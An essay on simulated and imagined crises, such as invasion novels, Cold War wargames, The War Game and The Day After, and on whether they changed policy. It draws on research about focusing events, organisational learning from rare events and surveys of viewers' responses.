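# Simulated and imagined crises as substitutes for real ones

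## Why reform often waits for disaster

A simulated crisis is a depiction or enactment of a disaster that has not happened. It can be a film, a novel, a written forecast, or an exercise in which officials sit around a table and respond to an invented emergency. Armies, ministries, broadcasters and campaign groups have produced simulated crises since at least the 1870s for many reasons, including the hope that people who watch or act out a disaster will repair the weakness behind it before anyone gets hurt.

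Governments often act on a warning only after a disaster. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report dangerous incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages. Analysts there noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts could only recommend changes, and their data did not reach the right people at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The organisational researcher Michal Tamuz (2004) recounts in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that the regulator took no corrective action until after several accidents.

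Psychology partly explains such delays. An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace-health professionals, points out that nobody in a current workforce has ever died in an accident. This is true however dangerous the work is, so it is a poor basis for judging risk. In laboratory experiments, too, people who learn the odds of a gamble by trying it choose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it is, while people who read a description of the odds give the rare outcome too much weight. This is one reason to think that describing a disaster vividly might do some good. But psychology does not explain why officials who fully accept that a danger exists still do nothing about it.

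### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He pictured policy making as three streams that mostly run separately: problems, proposals, and politics, which covers who holds office and what they are inclined to consider. Change becomes possible during a "policy window", a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. "Policy entrepreneurs" keep a proposal ready and try to join the streams when they get the chance. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, sets out and revises this account in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019).

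On this account, reform requires a known danger, a workable plan and political support. A ministry can know that a dam is weak and have the repair drawings ready, but nothing happens until politicians want to spend money on dams.

Windows can open slowly, as an indicator such as the unemployment rate gets worse. They can also open overnight because of a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland's working definition is an event that is rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, strikes a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw, and looks for effects in the following two years. *After Disaster* (1997) applies the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil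 spills and nuclear accidents.

Whether harm draws attention depends more on how concentrated it is in place and time than on how large it is in total. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people at once, so aviation produces more focusing events than the roads do. When Kingdon interviewed transport specialists, they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago.

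A disaster does not guarantee reform, however. Kingdon wrote that focusing events need to be accompanied by ideas already in circulation. The USA PATRIOT Act is a good example. President George W. Bush signed it in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It made terrorism-related crimes easier to prosecute, and Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years. Congress passed the act without waiting to learn why the attacks had succeeded. The national commission that investigated them began work more than a year later.

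A simulated crisis could not be a focusing event by Birkland's definition, which requires the event to be unexpected and outside the control of the people who stand to gain from it. That rules out a protest rally, and it would rule out a film premiere too. Kingdon's original definition was looser and included "a powerful symbol that catches on" and the personal experience of a policy maker. A film that millions watch looks rather like such a symbol, and a minister who has spent a day failing to contain a simulated epidemic has had something like that personal experience.

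Birkland wants to drop symbols and policymakers' personal experiences from Kingdon's definition of a focusing event, since neither happens at a definite time and place. The distinction is useful because Kingdon thought symbols reinforce a concern people already vaguely feel and seldom start one. Kingdon's example is the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs when people were already worried about them. If films and exercises work like symbols, they should be able to speed up a reform that already has supporters, but should rarely start a reform that has none.

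### What a real crisis supplies

A disaster gives reformers at least four things: attention, information about what fails, political cover and money, and someone to blame. A simulated crisis can provide some of these much better than others.

Attention is the easiest effect of a disaster to imitate. A television film can reach more people than most real accidents do, and an exercise can hold a cabinet minister's attention for a whole day. But this attention is weaker, because opponents of reform can answer that the event is made up. No oil company could say that about the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Officials also learn little about what to do from the attention an issue gets. Researchers call how much an issue is on people's minds its salience, and they distinguish it from people's views on what should be done.

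Real disasters provide less clear information than they seem to. Birkland's early work implied that an event clarifies what went wrong and narrows the debate, a picture Birkland now calls incomplete at best. The September 11 hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and broken into cockpits that did not lock, but the debate that followed went well beyond checkpoints and cockpit doors. Aviation specialists revived almost every security idea they had, including bomb detectors and controls on airport staff. Tamuz adds that after a single accident it is hard to tell a cause from a coincidence, and that fights over liability can hide the actual causes.

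An exercise can give better information only about how people act and how well plans work. Players can find out in an afternoon that two agencies both intend to use the same helicopters, or that nobody knows who may order an evacuation. But they cannot learn anything about the physical danger beyond what the designers put in. If the script has a levee give way at noon, the players learn how they cope with flooded streets, but not whether the levee would hold.

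Political cover and money are much harder to get from an invented event than from a real one. After a real disaster, a legislator can justify an expensive or unpopular vote by pointing to the deaths. Congress, for instance, funded school security after a series of school shootings. A minister who wants to spend money on an imagined danger has to explain why it should come before all the problems already hurting voters. An exercise may still be enough to get the spending approved if someone has already written the budget request, or it may produce a proposal that is funded only after a real disaster.

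Advocates who want change after a disaster usually argue that somebody's failure to adopt their policy let it happen. Environmental groups named the *Exxon Valdez* before congressional committees as often as they could, while oil companies talked about spills in general. An invented disaster has no culprit. At most, it lets officials see who would be held responsible, which may frighten one of them into acting. But having nobody to blame also lets people be more candid. People stop reporting when an organisation uses the same reports both to learn and to punish, so the American aviation reporting system gives limited immunity to pilots who report a violation. Players in an exercise can likewise admit that they don't know what to do, provided the organisers do not publish their names.

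### Learning from events that did not happen

Organisation theorists have asked whether anyone can learn properly from an event that never took place. The standard treatment is *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, by March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991). They observed that organisations learn from experience but have hardly any experience of rare events, and they described two strategies for learning more from the little there is.

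One way to learn more from rare events is to experience the few real ones more richly. Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, explain that members of an organisation can look at more aspects of an event as it unfolds, collect more interpretations from more kinds of people, and openly discuss their disagreements about which outcomes were good or bad. The result may be what March and colleagues called a "mosaic of conflicting lessons", which is uncomfortable but contains more information than a single official version would.

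The other strategy is to simulate experience. Reading notes posted in 2007 under the title *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer, March, Sproull & Tamuz (1991)* list "simulating near-events and hypothetical histories" among the paper's methods. The case for near-events is fairly strong. Suppose two aircraft in crowded airspace miss each other by fifty metres after a misheard instruction. The same conditions could have led to a collision, and perhaps only a gust of wind prevented it. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that chance alone separates a near accident from an accident, so studying near accidents gives them many more cases to learn from.

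In a hypothetical history, the investigator extends the same reasoning by changing a detail of the event, such as the weather or the time of day, and asking what would have followed. Each change adds a case to the sample, but the investigator has no real outcome to check it against.

In the abstract of *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March and colleagues warn that the methods are not guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. The first two correspond to the standards by which they judged learning, reliability and validity. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a later paper, defines learning as valid to the extent that people can use it to understand, predict and control events, and as reliable to the extent that their understanding is public, stable and shared. That paper follows four groups after the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994.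 The groups usually gained knowledge that was only partly valid and partly reliable, because politics shaped what each group learned.

A simulated crisis can easily be reliable without being valid, because its participants may all agree on a lesson that came from the script. Real near misses can also mislead. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks. An invented disaster avoids this problem because it normally ends badly, but it is more vulnerable to the other habits that *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009) lists, such as relying on prior beliefs and playing to audiences.

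The players in a crisis exercise are usually the people with the power to change something, but they may not be the ones who learn most from it. Borodzicz and van Haperen, in *Individual and group learning in crisis simulations*, raise the possibility that exercises mostly teach the designers, facilitators and observers, while what the players learn is harder to define or measure.

### Forms and aims

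Simulated crises take four main forms. Fiction tells an invented story to an audience that only watches or reads, as in *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. A written scenario describes step by step how events might unfold, and may be a story for readers or the script of an exercise. In a tabletop exercise, such as Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, people play decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis as the organisers give them news of it. In a wargame, players usually take opposing sides, and their choices change what happens next. The distinctions are loose, and organisers often call a tabletop exercise a wargame because it sounds better.

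People who use simulated or imagined crises may want to persuade someone, to find faults in a plan, or to rehearse a plan they already trust. According to *Success criteria for crisis management exercises*, from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for emergency planners, discussion-based exercises, which include tabletops and games, often familiarise people with plans. Operations-based exercises, which often run in real time, test the plans and find the gaps. That division is a little too neat, since people can also find gaps by talking. Written scenarios are also used in business strategy, where Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend them as an aid to decisions and learning in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

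A simulated crisis can be used to persuade people, to find faults in a plan or to rehearse it, but these aims conflict. Someone who wants to persuade has a reason to write a script in which everything collapses whatever the players do. Such a script is nearly useless for finding faults, because good and bad plans lead to the same ending. A rehearsal needs a plan that can succeed. When organisers claim to have achieved all three aims in one afternoon, a reader can reasonably ask which one the script was written for.

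### Five questions

Organisers, film-makers and officials all have reasons to say that a simulated crisis changed policy. Five questions help to test the claim:

1. Did it reach someone able to act?
2. Is there a record that they acted because of it?
3. Would the change have come anyway?
4. Did it last?
5. Did it fit the actual danger?

In an invented case, a country's dam regulator holds a tabletop exercise in March. In the script, a large dam collapses at night above a town of 30,000 people, and the players discover that the town's warning sirens get their power from a station at the foot of the dam. The following January, parliament votes 40 million for new sirens below every large dam, and the organisers announce that their exercise caused the vote.

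The finding reached people who could act on it because the sixty participants included the regulator's director and an official who drafts the interior ministry's budget. The other fifty-eight were engineers, academics and junior planners. If only the engineers had attended, the finding might have been ignored, as the Boeing 757 reports were.

The best evidence that an exercise influenced reform is a document from the time. For example, a budget official's memo requesting money for sirens would be strong evidence if it cited the after-action report, the written account of what the exercise revealed and what should be fixed. A minister's recollection twelve years later would be weaker, and an announcement by the exercise's organisers would count for very little.

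It is usually hardest to establish whether the change would have come anyway. In the invented case, a flood killed two hundred people across the border in June. The flood is a confound, another event at the same time that could explain the change. The ministry had also asked for siren money in both previous years. The April memo came before the flood, which suggests the exercise had some influence, but the vote came afterwards, and a neighbouring country that saw the flood on television bought sirens without holding an exercise. Most likely, the sirens were funded because of the flood, and the exercise only added a separate power supply. People also credit real disasters with changes that were already under way. Birkland cites earlier research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who judged that American civilian nuclear power was for practical purposes dead by 1974, yet many people believe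 the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 caused the industry's collapse.

Six years later the change has partly lasted, but an inspector finds that a third of the sirens do not work because parliament stopped paying for maintenance in the third year.

Engineers are best placed to judge whether the exercise matched the real risk. Their surveys, finished before the exercise, found that the main risk is that the dam's spillway is too small and water would pour over the top in a long storm. The town would have a day's warning, and residents could leave without sirens. A larger spillway would cost 300 million. The exercise's designers knew this but chose to simulate a sudden collapse at night because it was more gripping.

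Legislators tend to choose measures that are affordable and feasible after real disasters too. Americans blamed school shootings on guns, video games, lax parenting and thin school budgets, and Congress passed harsher penalties and security funding, which it could legislate. In the invented country, parliament funded protection against the less likely type of dam failure and has not yet discussed the spillway.

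## Invasion stories and official war games, 1871 to 1965

### Invasion novels and the Secret Service Bureau

In May 1871, a few months after Prussia and its allies had beaten France, *Blackwood's Magazine* printed an anonymous story, *The Battle of Dorking*. In it, an old man tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking army landed in England fifty years earlier, routed a muddled force of regulars and volunteers in the hills south of London, and brought down the British Empire. The author was George Chesney, a military engineer who wanted a stronger army. The story sold tens of thousands of copies as a pamphlet, and that September the prime minister, William Gladstone, warned the public against alarmism in a speech.

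The story reached people who could act, but it is much harder to find anything they did because of it. The main army reform of the time, which stopped officers from buying their commissions, was already before Parliament when the story came out. Chesney's clearest effect was on other writers, who wrote invasion stories for the next forty years.

The most successful of them was William Le Queux, a journalist and thriller writer. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* serialised his *The Invasion of 1910*, in which a German army marches through eastern England and takes London. The newspaper's owner had him change the Germans' route to pass through towns where the paper could sell more copies. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who was campaigning for compulsory military training, endorsed the story. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), Le Queux claimed to be telling the truth through fiction, and wrote that more than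 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain. He had many competitors. The CIA's *In Service of Empire* conservatively estimates that three hundred spy novels were printed between 1901 and 1914.

Readers wrote to Le Queux about German waiters, barbers and tourists who struck them as suspicious. Le Queux passed reports on to a friend, Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the small War Office section that looked for foreign spies. On 30 March 1909, a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, met in secret to consider foreign espionage. Edmonds was its first witness, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*.

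Edmonds's main evidence was a count of suspicious cases that people had reported: 5 in 1907, 47 in 1908, and 24 in the first three months of 1909. One informant reported nearly running over a cyclist near Portsmouth who was looking at a map and swore in German. Edmonds admitted that he had no regular system for detecting spies and depended on casual information. His rising numbers therefore measured public attention to spies, which Le Queux and the newspapers had spent three years building.

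The subcommittee nevertheless concluded that "an extensive system of German espionage exists in this country". It recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which began work that October. The bureau's home section became MI5, and its foreign section became MI6.

Few, if any, of the spies in Edmonds's evidence seem to have existed. German naval intelligence paid a small number of agents in Britain, but it wanted to know about warships and dockyards, and historians have not found the secret army of invasion scouts that Le Queux described in *Spies of the Kaiser*. The publisher of a modern edition of the book, introduced by the intelligence historian Nicholas Hiley, exaggerates a little in calling MI5's early work a "hunt for a non-existent enemy". When war broke out in August 1914, the home secretary announced the arrest of twenty-one spies or suspected spies, a figure Hiley has since disputed.

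The same publisher says that *Spies of the Kaiser* played a major part in the formation of MI5. This is doubtful for the book itself, because the subcommittee was already meeting in March of the year it appeared. Le Queux's earlier novel and the letters from readers are more likely to have done so. There were also other causes. Hiley recounts in *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* that in June 1907 a group led by the military correspondent of *The Times* visited Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, to seek support for an official inquiry into a German attack. In March 1909 Parliament was arguing about whether Germany was building battleships faster than Britain. Britain would probably have set up some kind of counter-espionage service before 1914 without Le Queux, but his stories helped to supply the evidence and may well have brought the date forward.

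The bureau was clearly a lasting change, since both halves still exist. It matched the actual danger much less well, because ministers had accepted a largely false picture of German spying when they created it, though it was then available to catch real agents during the war.

### What officials learned from playing at war

Armies had long used wargames to practise moving troops. In the mid-1950s, RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed games about what governments would do. Teams of specialists played the leaders of different countries and wrote down their moves, and referees decided the results. By the early 1960s the Pentagon had an office for such games, the Joint War Games Agency.

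Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, took part in many official war games. In a 1986 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he said that a scenario brought a red team and a blue team to the point where they had to make a drastic decision. It might begin with an uprising in East Germany, followed by a Soviet move to occupy West Berlin. A control team then fed both sides misinformation to push them into more aggressive action.

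Schelling had expected that these games would easily produce a nuclear war, but players hardly ever came close. He thought that senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in a game, and that they assumed Soviet leaders were cautious too. The games are much weaker evidence about Soviet leaders than about the American players, because similar Americans played the Soviet side. In one American exercise in 1983, the players did end up in a nuclear war.

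The games were better at exposing faults in procedures. American, British, French and German players once tested an agreement that divided a crisis into stages and settled the decisions for each stage in advance. After two and a half days they agreed that its main effect had been to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. Schelling also recalled learning that a platoon sent within a day could do the work of a much larger force sent later.

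### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The SIGMA games applied this method to Vietnam. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* dates that game to 6–9 April 1964, four months before Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. The game was meant to test the strategies officials were proposing for an escalating war. It had three teams of about fifteen players each, from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. Referees decided the results by judgement, without fixed rules. A second game followed in September.

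According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the senior players included McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The games correctly projected that bombing North Vietnam would fail and that the United States would get stuck in a long, costly war that caused serious political trouble at home.

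The Hoover Institution also says that the games correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land marines at Da Nang, both in March 1965. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the games while also working on the real plans, so the correct dates may only show that somebody knew the plans. The forecast that bombing would fail is more interesting, because it contradicted what several of the most powerful players believed.

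John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council also used evidence from the games in their discussions. But the magazine found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to President Johnson, who had to make the decision.

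LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games as useless or biased. One complaint, that the games gave too little weight to airpower, had some merit because the referees themselves had decided how well bombing would work.

Policymakers were also used to such exercises. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* mentions that senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year, so one gloomy result did not stand out. The timing could also be poor. The agency held SIGMA II-65, with less senior players, from 26 to 30 July 1965, and on 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

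In Kingdon's terms, the games clarified the problem but did not provide a proposal that Johnson was willing to adopt. A player who accepted that bombing would fail still had to recommend something else, and the main alternatives were to negotiate from a weak position or to let South Vietnam fall. No president wanted to defend either to voters. This explanation is an inference, since no memo records Johnson weighing the games and rejecting them, but it would explain why the forecast had so little effect even on people who had attended the games.

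### *Red Alert* and the hotline

Schelling thought a paperback thriller had explained better than the experts how an accidental nuclear war could start. Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In the novel, an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without permission, and the two governments bargain desperately to prevent a full war. According to a teaching guide quoted in Isegoria's *The Genesis of Dr. Strangelove* (2010), somebody handed Schelling the book on a flight in 1958.

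People sometimes credit *Red Alert* with leading to the direct line between Washington and Moscow. The book's link to Schelling is well documented. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that the novel was more thoughtful than any non-fiction available on how a war might start. He admired George for making the general's task difficult and still finding a plausible way to do it, and did not much care whether the Air Force was really organised as George described. He thought the bargaining at the end deserved the most attention.

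Schelling argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. After an accident, each government has to guess whether the other is about to attack, and whoever waits may lose the weapons needed to strike back. It would help if one side could tell the other that an accident had happened and ask it "to sit still until the dust settles". If both sides had put their forces on alert, they would also need a way to agree to stand down together, because neither would want to go first. Schelling therefore wanted "facilities for quick negotiation".

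But the idea of a direct line was older than the novel. Electrospaces' *Washington-Moscow Direct Communications Link or Hotline* (2012) says that the Soviet Union raised it publicly in 1954 and that Schelling proposed it in 1958. Others also pushed for it, including Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor who lobbied both presidential candidates in 1960. Resistance in the State Department, the American military and the Kremlin delayed it.

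The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 overcame that resistance. It took the Americans nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a tougher one arrived before they had finished their reply. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed a direct link on 12 December, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June. The line, which connected teletype machines rather than telephones, opened on 30 August.

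The American proposal was part of a paper on reducing the risk of war through "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". That wording is very close to Schelling's description of the problem, so his work, and through it the novel, may have influenced how officials understood what had gone wrong. But the two governments built the line because of a real near miss in Cuba, and they would probably have built it even if George had never written the novel.

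The hotline suited the danger, and it has lasted. Its limits are easy to miss in a story where both leaders want peace. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages on it while they worked towards a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier also used it to threaten military action. Johnson responded by moving warships closer to Syria.

### The BBC and *The War Game*

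In 1965 British officials had to consider whether the public should see *The War Game*, a documentary-style drama by the young BBC director Peter Watkins that simulated a nuclear attack on Britain. *Who banned The War Game?* (Cook, 2017) uses Cabinet Office files to reconstruct the events that followed.

The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had been the government's most senior civil servant and had led its secret planning for nuclear war. Early in September he told his successor in that post, Sir Burke Trend, that the government should see the film before the BBC decided whether to show it. On 8 September Normanbrook and the director-general, Sir Hugh Greene, had lunch with a minister. According to a memo written that day, both men assumed the film would not be shown, and Greene was prepared to announce this as the BBC's own decision.

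Trend and other officials watched the film on 24 September. In a draft note three days later, he suggested that, by the standards of television violence, they could not object to it as a horror film. They could object only that it was misleading or that showing it would be politically inconvenient. Trend worried that it would alarm people and reopen the argument about Britain's nuclear weapons. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, was more careful and decided on 12 October that the government should offer no view. Officials gave Normanbrook their criticisms on 5 November, and he wrote to Greene the same day that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it".

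On 26 November the BBC announced that it had decided, without outside pressure, that the film was too horrifying to broadcast. Greene's chief assistant, Oliver Whitley, thought the corporation had a duty to show it "come hell or high water", according to the BBC's *The War Game*.

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the decision. *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game* (Chapman, 2006) attributes it to Normanbrook, with Greene's support, after they had consulted officials. Cook gives the government a larger role. No surviving document records the final decision, but the September memo and Normanbrook's letter make it hard to believe that the BBC ignored the government's wishes.

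The files show that officials expected the film to affect public opinion, but not whether it would have or in which direction. Watkins's supporters in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament hoped that viewers would turn against the bomb. But the government was then reviewing civil defence to save money, and Trend feared that the film would make it harder to persuade people to accept the results. Cook points out that viewers who saw how badly rescue services would cope might have demanded that the government spend far more on them.

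The film had a limited cinema release in 1966 and won an Oscar. Campaigners showed it in public halls for years, but the BBC did not broadcast it until 1985. The government went ahead with its cuts in February 1966 and had disbanded the volunteer Civil Defence Corps by January 1968.

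## How viewers responded to The Day After, 1983

Unlike the BBC with *The War Game*, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, its film about a nuclear attack, as planned. About 100 million people watched the film, which is set in Kansas and Missouri, on Sunday 20 November 1983. No earlier television film had drawn so many viewers. Researchers knew the date weeks ahead, so several teams could question people before and after the broadcast.

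The film's first half follows people in Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence, among them a surgeon, a farming family preparing for a wedding and an airman from a missile base, while news bulletins report a worsening crisis in Germany. Then American missiles rise from silos in the surrounding fields, and people realise that Soviet missiles will arrive in about half an hour. After the attack, many survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. The government advises farmers to scrape several inches of contaminated soil off their land, and the farmers scoff. The film leaves open which side launched first, and it ends with a caption warning that a real attack would probably be worse.

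### From a newspaper story to a television film

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, got the idea for *The Day After* from seeing *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, according to Overpeck's *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012). The thriller had opened two weeks before the real accident at Three Mile Island.

Some of the source material was fiction too. In late 1978 the editors of the *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida decided to describe what a nuclear warhead would do to their city. The head of the Arms Control Association, an American group, found them a freelance journalist, Nan Randall, and the paper ran her story over four days from 25 February 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, then asked her to write a similar one, "Charlottesville", to go with its report on the effects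 of nuclear war.

In *'The Day After'*, an article for the association's magazine, Webb (2019) says that "Charlottesville" caught the attention of the film's writer, Edward Hume, and its director, Nicholas Meyer. Hume's published list of sources does include the congressional report. Michael Riordan, who republished the report as a book in 1982, would like to think that the newspaper story eventually led to the film, but admits he cannot prove it.

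Stoddard described the film as apolitical. This suited the network, which was worried about losing advertisers. The film-makers cut a reference to the Pershing missiles the United States was about to deploy in West Germany, but they turned down help from the Department of Defense, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. Hume's sources either supported disarmament or stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be. Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". One of President Reagan's defence officials had said that Americans could survive a nuclear war by sheltering in ditches covered with doors and earth.

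### What the two sides expected

The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people marched for a freeze in New York in June 1982, but by the autumn of 1983 the movement was losing momentum, and the Senate had just rejected a freeze resolution. One campaigner told the *New York Times* that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

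Nuclear freeze groups obtained copies of the film in advance and organised viewing parties, particularly in churches, schools and colleges. They trained local members to give interviews and advertised a free telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR. One group handed out 200,000 viewing guides, and ABC distributed half a million of its own. Campaigners also worried that the film might make people feel too helpless to act, as Powell (2023) describes in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*.

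Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared nearly the same thing that the campaigners hoped for. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Kevin Hopkins, a White House aide, saw the film early and was convinced that it could significantly affect public opinion, as he wrote in a memo headed *The Day After* (Hopkins, 1983). The administration prepared a publicity campaign to limit the damage. In a draft speech for Reagan, Hopkins also made a good objection to the freeze itself, which was that everything in the film could still happen after a freeze because both countries would keep the thousands of warheads they already had.

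Both sides assumed that viewers would absorb the film's message and then act on it.

### Quiet hotlines

Medical and psychiatric associations warned that the film might cause distress. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff for the night, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, cleared their schedules for the next day. Several organisations set up telephone lines for distressed viewers.

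Hardly anyone rang the hotlines. An operator near Washington said that people seemed to have reacted thoughtfully and that the film had not started "the chain of terror we expected". Some viewers did leave the room during the attack, and some schoolchildren told reporters the next day that they would rather die than survive a nuclear war. Others asked when the film was supposed to get scary.

ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were favourable. The evidence about calls to the White House is less clear. Overpeck reports that its operators needed a day to count them all. But the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies, including many on this film, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), and concluded that the White House, Congress, the networks and the newspapers were not flooded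 with calls or letters. Both accounts could be right if many people rang the White House that night and few did later.

People contacted the freeze groups and called the number they had advertised, but mostly to ask for information. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, and a panel discussion in St. Louis filled a university auditorium. These were good turnouts for local events, but far smaller than the New York march seventeen months earlier. The film kept existing groups busy for a week but did not start a new mass movement.

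Viewers who wanted to act also got little guidance. In a live discussion right after the film, presenter Ted Koppel asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether ordinary Americans could do anything. Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies. When Koppel asked what else they could do, Shultz did not answer.

### What the surveys found

The clearest result is that the film did not change what people wanted the government to do. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film aired. They found no turn against armaments and no new anti-nuclear crusade. A poll from George Washington University, where team member William Adams worked, found that support for a nuclear freeze stayed the same.

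Reagan unexpectedly gained support among viewers. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, people's tendency to back their president in a crisis. The effect usually requires a real crisis, but a fictional one may have been enough here. Shultz's appearance immediately after the film may also have helped.

Other researchers also found that opinions about policy did not change. Fiske cites fourteen papers on the question, none of which found an effect. Some used national samples and others a single classroom, and they tested people anywhere from minutes to months after the film. A 1970 study of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the atomic bombings, had also found no effect. Adams tested opinions again in February 1987, when ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Before the series, 49 per cent of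 his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, compared with 50 per cent of those he polled again afterwards, according to EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank.

The film had much more effect on what people thought about and how they imagined a nuclear war. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned a panel before and after the broadcast. Fiske reports that their respondents spent more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards, particularly if they were less educated, had read newspaper articles about the film or had discussed it with someone. Both Feldman and Sigelman and another team found that people had become much more pessimistic about shelters, food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival. The second half of the film deals with these subjects, so viewers did learn from it.

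The extra attention faded after several weeks, and people's moods may have recovered sooner. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, tested 37 people immediately before and after they watched the film. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility also increased. Three days later, the 19 people who returned a final questionnaire were roughly back to their original levels. The sample was small and far from typical, since about half watched in a Unitarian church and 13 people were already active in anti-nuclear groups. The researchers also compared their results with an older study of students who watched a film about woodworking accidents. Men's anxiety rose by 14 points after that film and by 11 after *The Day After*.

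Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found the widest range of effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought more about nuclear war, were less confident that they would survive one and had less desire to. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet more of them intended to do something against nuclear war, especially among those who had watched the film.

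### Why these results can all be true

These studies seem to disagree mainly because they measured different things. A woman who already favoured a freeze in October might think about nuclear war every day for two weeks after the film, give up on the idea of a basement shelter and ring a free number for a leaflet. Schofield and Pavelchak would count her as strongly affected, but a poll about policy would not detect any change because she would give the same answer about the freeze as before.

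Support also had little room to grow, since Fiske reports that 77 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze by both countries. Nor did the film propose a policy. The Spectator's *The day after*, a review in the British magazine that week, compared it unfavourably with *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), the novel that turned many Americans against slavery. The reviewer thought a viewer could as easily conclude that the United States needed more weapons as that it needed fewer. This is plausible, because people who believe that weapons prevent war have as much reason to fear the attack in the film as people who believe that weapons cause it. Fiske explains that thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen the views people already hold. A television programme followed two families with opposite views on disarmament, and each felt that the film had confirmed its view.

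The surrounding publicity makes the film's own effect harder to isolate. Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes occurred across their whole sample, including people who had not watched. Those people had still seen the magazine covers and heard the arguments, so comparing viewers with non-viewers could show no difference even if the film and its publicity had changed both groups. This may be why a study in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found no effect from watching the film. The same study found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, which would also distort such comparisons.

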